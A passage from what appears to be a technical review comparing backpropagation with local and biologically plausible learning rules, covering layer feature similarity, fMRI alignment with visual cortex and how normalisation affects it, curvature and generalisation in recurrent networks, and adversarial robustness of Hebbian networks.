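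In linear probes, the features in ELL's early layers were more linearly separable than those in BPTT's, but separability then fell towards the output. DECOLLE's features were less separable at every depth. With both STDL and BPTT, separability started low and rose substantially in the middle and later layers.

In ELL, as in greedy training of ordinary networks, each layer is trained to reduce its own loss, not to help the layers above. Ma and colleagues call this problem weak coupling, and it worsens with each extra cut. When they divided a ResNet-18 evenly into three, five, seven and nine blocks with linear heads, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 91.8%, 90.7%, 85.9% and 85.5%, and the probe results moved further from BPTT's. Belilovsky and colleagues had found a similar early rise and later plateau with linear heads in ordinary networks.

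STDL counters this by using as few blocks as the memory limit allows and giving each block the largest head that fits. Head size is probably not the main factor. Reducing every head to one layer and a classifier lowered accuracy by about one point, whereas single-layer blocks with linear heads reached only 88.4%.

Ma and colleagues regard the similarity to BPTT as a compelling explanation for STDL's accuracy, but the similarity could be a by-product of having fewer cuts and better heads. They argue theoretically that a larger head can extract at least as much information about the label as a smaller one. That doesn't imply similar features, since two layers can carry the same amount of information in different forms. Matching end-to-end features also seems unnecessary, because greedy training produced a different class geometry and slightly higher accuracy in Mansur and Zylberberg's widest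 networks.

### Resemblance to the visual cortex

Features can also be compared with the brain's. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, April 2026) compared four learning rules and an untrained network in one small convolutional architecture. One rule was spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which strengthens a connection if the sending unit fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. Leutenegger trained five networks with each rule on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images.

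The brain data were functional MRI (fMRI) scans of three people looking at 720 photographs of objects. For every pair of photographs, the analysis computes how different the two response patterns are, as one minus their correlation. The patterns run across voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) for a person and across units for a network. The score is the rank correlation between the network's table of differences and the person's:

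| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | V1 | V2 | LOC | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 | 0.029 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Average of the other two people | – | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

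V1 and V2 are the first two visual areas of the cortex, and LOC and IT are later areas involved in recognising objects. The scores are tiny, but so is the agreement between people. In V1, the untrained network matched each person about as well as the other two people did, and every trained network scored lower. In LOC, every trained network except the one trained with feedback alignment scored clearly higher than the untrained network, but the trained networks did not differ significantly from one another. In IT, none of the networks could be told apart.

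The V1 result may mean that the architecture alone produces the features of early vision and training damages them, or that the test is too easy. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, found that each image's average brightness alone scored 0.054 in V1, so a high score there is weak evidence of brain-like features. The untrained network also led only when the test images were larger than the training images, which were 32 pixels wide. At that size, the untrained and backpropagation networks scored the same.

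### How normalisation created the lead

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (Leutenegger, November 2026) traced most of the untrained networks' lead to how the brain data were prepared. Some voxels respond more than others to almost any image, so every response pattern contains a common profile. If the analysis doesn't remove this profile, the correlation between two patterns depends heavily on how strongly each image evokes it.

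Suppose each image evokes the profile, at strength 3 if its contrast is high and 1 if it is low, plus an unrelated pattern of its own with size 1. Two high-contrast images then correlate at 0.9 and two low-contrast images at 0.5, although the images' own patterns are equally unrelated in both pairs. Subtracting the profile at its average strength of 2 gives a correlation of 0.5 for both pairs.

The April analysis had normalised each voxel over the whole experiment. But all 720 photographs came from a single scanning session, so that session's profile remained. Leutenegger compared the untrained network's V1 lead over backpropagation under three conventions, and repeated the test on a second dataset with eight people:

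| Normalisation of each voxel | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

Both networks predicted the strength of the brain's response to each image about equally well. The untrained network scored higher because response strength dominated the brain's table of differences, and it dominated the untrained network's table more than the other network's. Removing response strength from both tables changed the untrained network's lead in the second dataset from +0.116 to −0.009. This explanation is incomplete because a lead of 0.023 remained in the first dataset with Euclidean distance, which the common profile cannot affect.

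A fitted readout avoids the problem, because a constant term for each voxel absorbs the profile. With this readout, the network trained with backpropagation predicted V1 responses better than the untrained network in both datasets. It also did better than the other three rules in the first dataset, the only one where Leutenegger tested them. In the second dataset, with features pooled to a 4 × 4 grid, the typical correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.395 for backpropagation and 0.342 for the untrained network. Simple maps of brightness and contrast did better than both, at 0.417.

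In object-selective cortex, backpropagation's advantage over the untrained network was more robust. It remained in the first dataset after the network's units were standardised, and it appeared in all eight people in the second. The untrained control is as important here as it was in Hao and colleagues' audit of random feedback, because without it the V1 scores would have looked like evidence about learning.

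The trained rules are harder to compare with each other. Backpropagation's accuracy was almost 18 points higher than that of any other rule, so its better fit to V1 could come from better training in general. Feedback alignment and STDP also started with weights about 2.4 times as large. Predictive coding and STDP trained only the convolutional layers, and backpropagation trained the final layers.

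*Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* (Liu, Yang and Cueva, 2025) compared BPTT with e-prop, a rule for recurrent networks that omits part of the gradient. At equal task accuracy, the two rules produced networks about equally similar to neural recordings. The architecture and initial conditions could matter more for this similarity than the learning rule.

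### Generalisation at equal training accuracy

Networks with the same training accuracy can differ on new data. *Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) tested this in recurrent networks, where hidden activity at each time step depends on activity at the step before. A weight affects the loss through the unit it feeds and, at later steps, through other units connected to that one. Backpropagation through time (BPTT) follows all of these paths. The three alternative learning rules, including a version of e-prop, omit the paths that a synapse could not plausibly track. Under these rules, each synapse combines a trace of its recent activity with an error signal.

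The tasks were classifying MNIST digits presented as a sequence, generating a pattern over time, and deciding whether two stimuli, separated by a delay, matched. Training accuracy was mostly similar, but the gap between training and test accuracy was larger and more variable with the truncated rules.

Liu and colleagues explain this by the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from a solution. They measure it by the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Moving the weights a small distance $s$ from a minimum in the most sensitive direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$. New data shift the loss surface slightly, and the same shift raises the loss more where the curvature is high. In the experiments, the truncated rules quickly moved into regions of high curvature,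 and runs with higher curvature tended to generalise worse.

Step size may explain why. Split a truncated update signal into a part along the true gradient $g$ and an error $e$ at right angles to it:

$$\hat g = \rho\, g + e.$$

Near a minimum, let $w$ be the distance from it along a direction with curvature $\lambda$. The gradient there is $\lambda w$. If $e$ has no component in that direction, a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

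$$w \leftarrow (1 - \rho\eta\lambda)\,w.$$

The distance shrinks only if $\lambda < 2/(\rho\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, BPTT (for which $\rho = 1$) can settle only in minima with curvature below 20, while the limit for a rule with $\rho = 0.1$ is 200. Liu and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with 1 instead of 2, for a network with one output and a loss only at the last time step. In their experiments $\rho$ was between 0.02 and 0.3, which raises the limit by a factor of 3 to 50.

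They tested the explanation by multiplying BPTT's updates by $\rho$. Curvature then changed in much the same way as under the truncated rule, and generalisation also worsened. The modified BPTT still moved in the direction of the true gradient, so the smaller step was enough to produce the effect.

Raising the learning rate alone doesn't solve this problem, because it also enlarges $e$. If the gradient cosine is 0.1, an update must be ten times as long as BPTT's to move as far along the gradient. When Liu and colleagues scaled up a truncated rule this way, the networks' values overflowed. They suggest starting with a high learning rate and then lowering it, and give preliminary results for this.

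The link between curvature and generalisation is weaker than the link between step size and curvature. The bound allows a truncated rule to settle in a sharper minimum but does not force it to. Curvature also depends on the scale of a network's weights. A network with output $w_1w_2x$ computes the same function with weights $(1, 1)$ as with $(0.1, 10)$, but if the target is $x$ and the input is 1, the curvature is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Liu and colleagues also tried measures that correct for scale, and they acknowledge that the relationship is messy and that other factors probably contribute.

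Later evidence is mixed. Liu, Yang and Cueva found similar dynamics in networks trained with e-prop and BPTT at comparable accuracy, but this does not test the claim about curvature. In Ma and colleagues' spiking networks, omitting all gradients across time barely changed test accuracy on still images. The networks received the same image at every step, so they had little need to assign credit across time. On event-camera recordings, where the input changes, accuracy still fell by less than one point. Truncation may therefore matter mainly in tasks that depend on memory, such as comparing stimuli across a delay.

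### Attacks, few examples and new tasks

Local rules might also have advantages that ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure. In *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) trained hidden layers with a competitive Hebbian rule related to Oja's, and the output layer with a mixture of Hebbian learning and weight perturbation. They compared this with backpropagation and an earlier Hebbian method by Krotov and Hopfield.

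On MNIST, the new rule was the most robust to adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause errors. Under the stronger of two attacks, its accuracy stayed stable until the changes reached a tenth of the pixel range, while backpropagation's fell sharply. With one labelled example per class, its accuracy was 45% to 55%, higher than backpropagation's, while the Krotov–Hopfield method reached only 10% to 20%.

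The learned features may explain the Hebbian rule's advantage over backpropagation. Backpropagation strengthened connections from the edges of digits, which help to tell classes apart. The Hebbian rule favoured central strokes that many versions of a digit share. These strokes are less useful for fine distinctions but may change less between examples. Sparsity is unlikely to explain the advantage, since about 90% of the weights were zero under both rules.

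However, these tests required all weights to be zero or positive, which handicaps backpropagation. In a network with one hidden layer, the constraint lowered backpropagation's ordinary test accuracy from 98.3% to 94.5%. Both attacks relied on the network's gradients, so they can fail when those gradients are uninformative, even if the network is not robust. Inoue and colleagues did not report an attack that avoids gradients. Their results therefore don't show that Hebbian learning is more robust than ordinary backpropagation. Siddiqui and colleagues found the opposite tendency on ImageNet, where blockwise training produced networks that were less robust to blur and noise than those trained end to end.

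The objective and the head seem to matter as much as the learning rule for transfer to new tasks, judging by Brenig and Timofte's tests of goodness losses and Xiong and colleagues' changes to the heads.

The evidence on forgetting is weaker. It comes mainly from Song and colleagues' task-switching test, in which predictive coding did better than backpropagation, but the networks were very small.

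| Measure | Rules compared | Finding | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA and linear probes, by layer (Ma and colleagues) | BPTT and three local methods | STDL's features resemble BPTT's; those of ELL and DECOLLE diverge | Heads and number of blocks differ between methods |
| Match to human fMRI (Leutenegger) | Backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding, STDP, no training | The untrained network's V1 lead depends mostly on normalisation; backpropagation beats no training in object areas | Trained networks' accuracy ranges from 39% to 75% |
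| Match to neural recordings (Liu, Yang and Cueva) | BPTT and e-prop | Similar at equal task accuracy | Architecture and initial conditions can matter more than the rule |
| Generalisation gap and curvature (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues) | BPTT and three truncated rules | Truncated rules generalise worse and reach sharper minima | Smaller steps along the gradient |
| Adversarial attacks and one-shot learning (Inoue and colleagues) | Backpropagation and two Hebbian methods | The new Hebbian rule does best | Non-negative weights handicap backpropagation |
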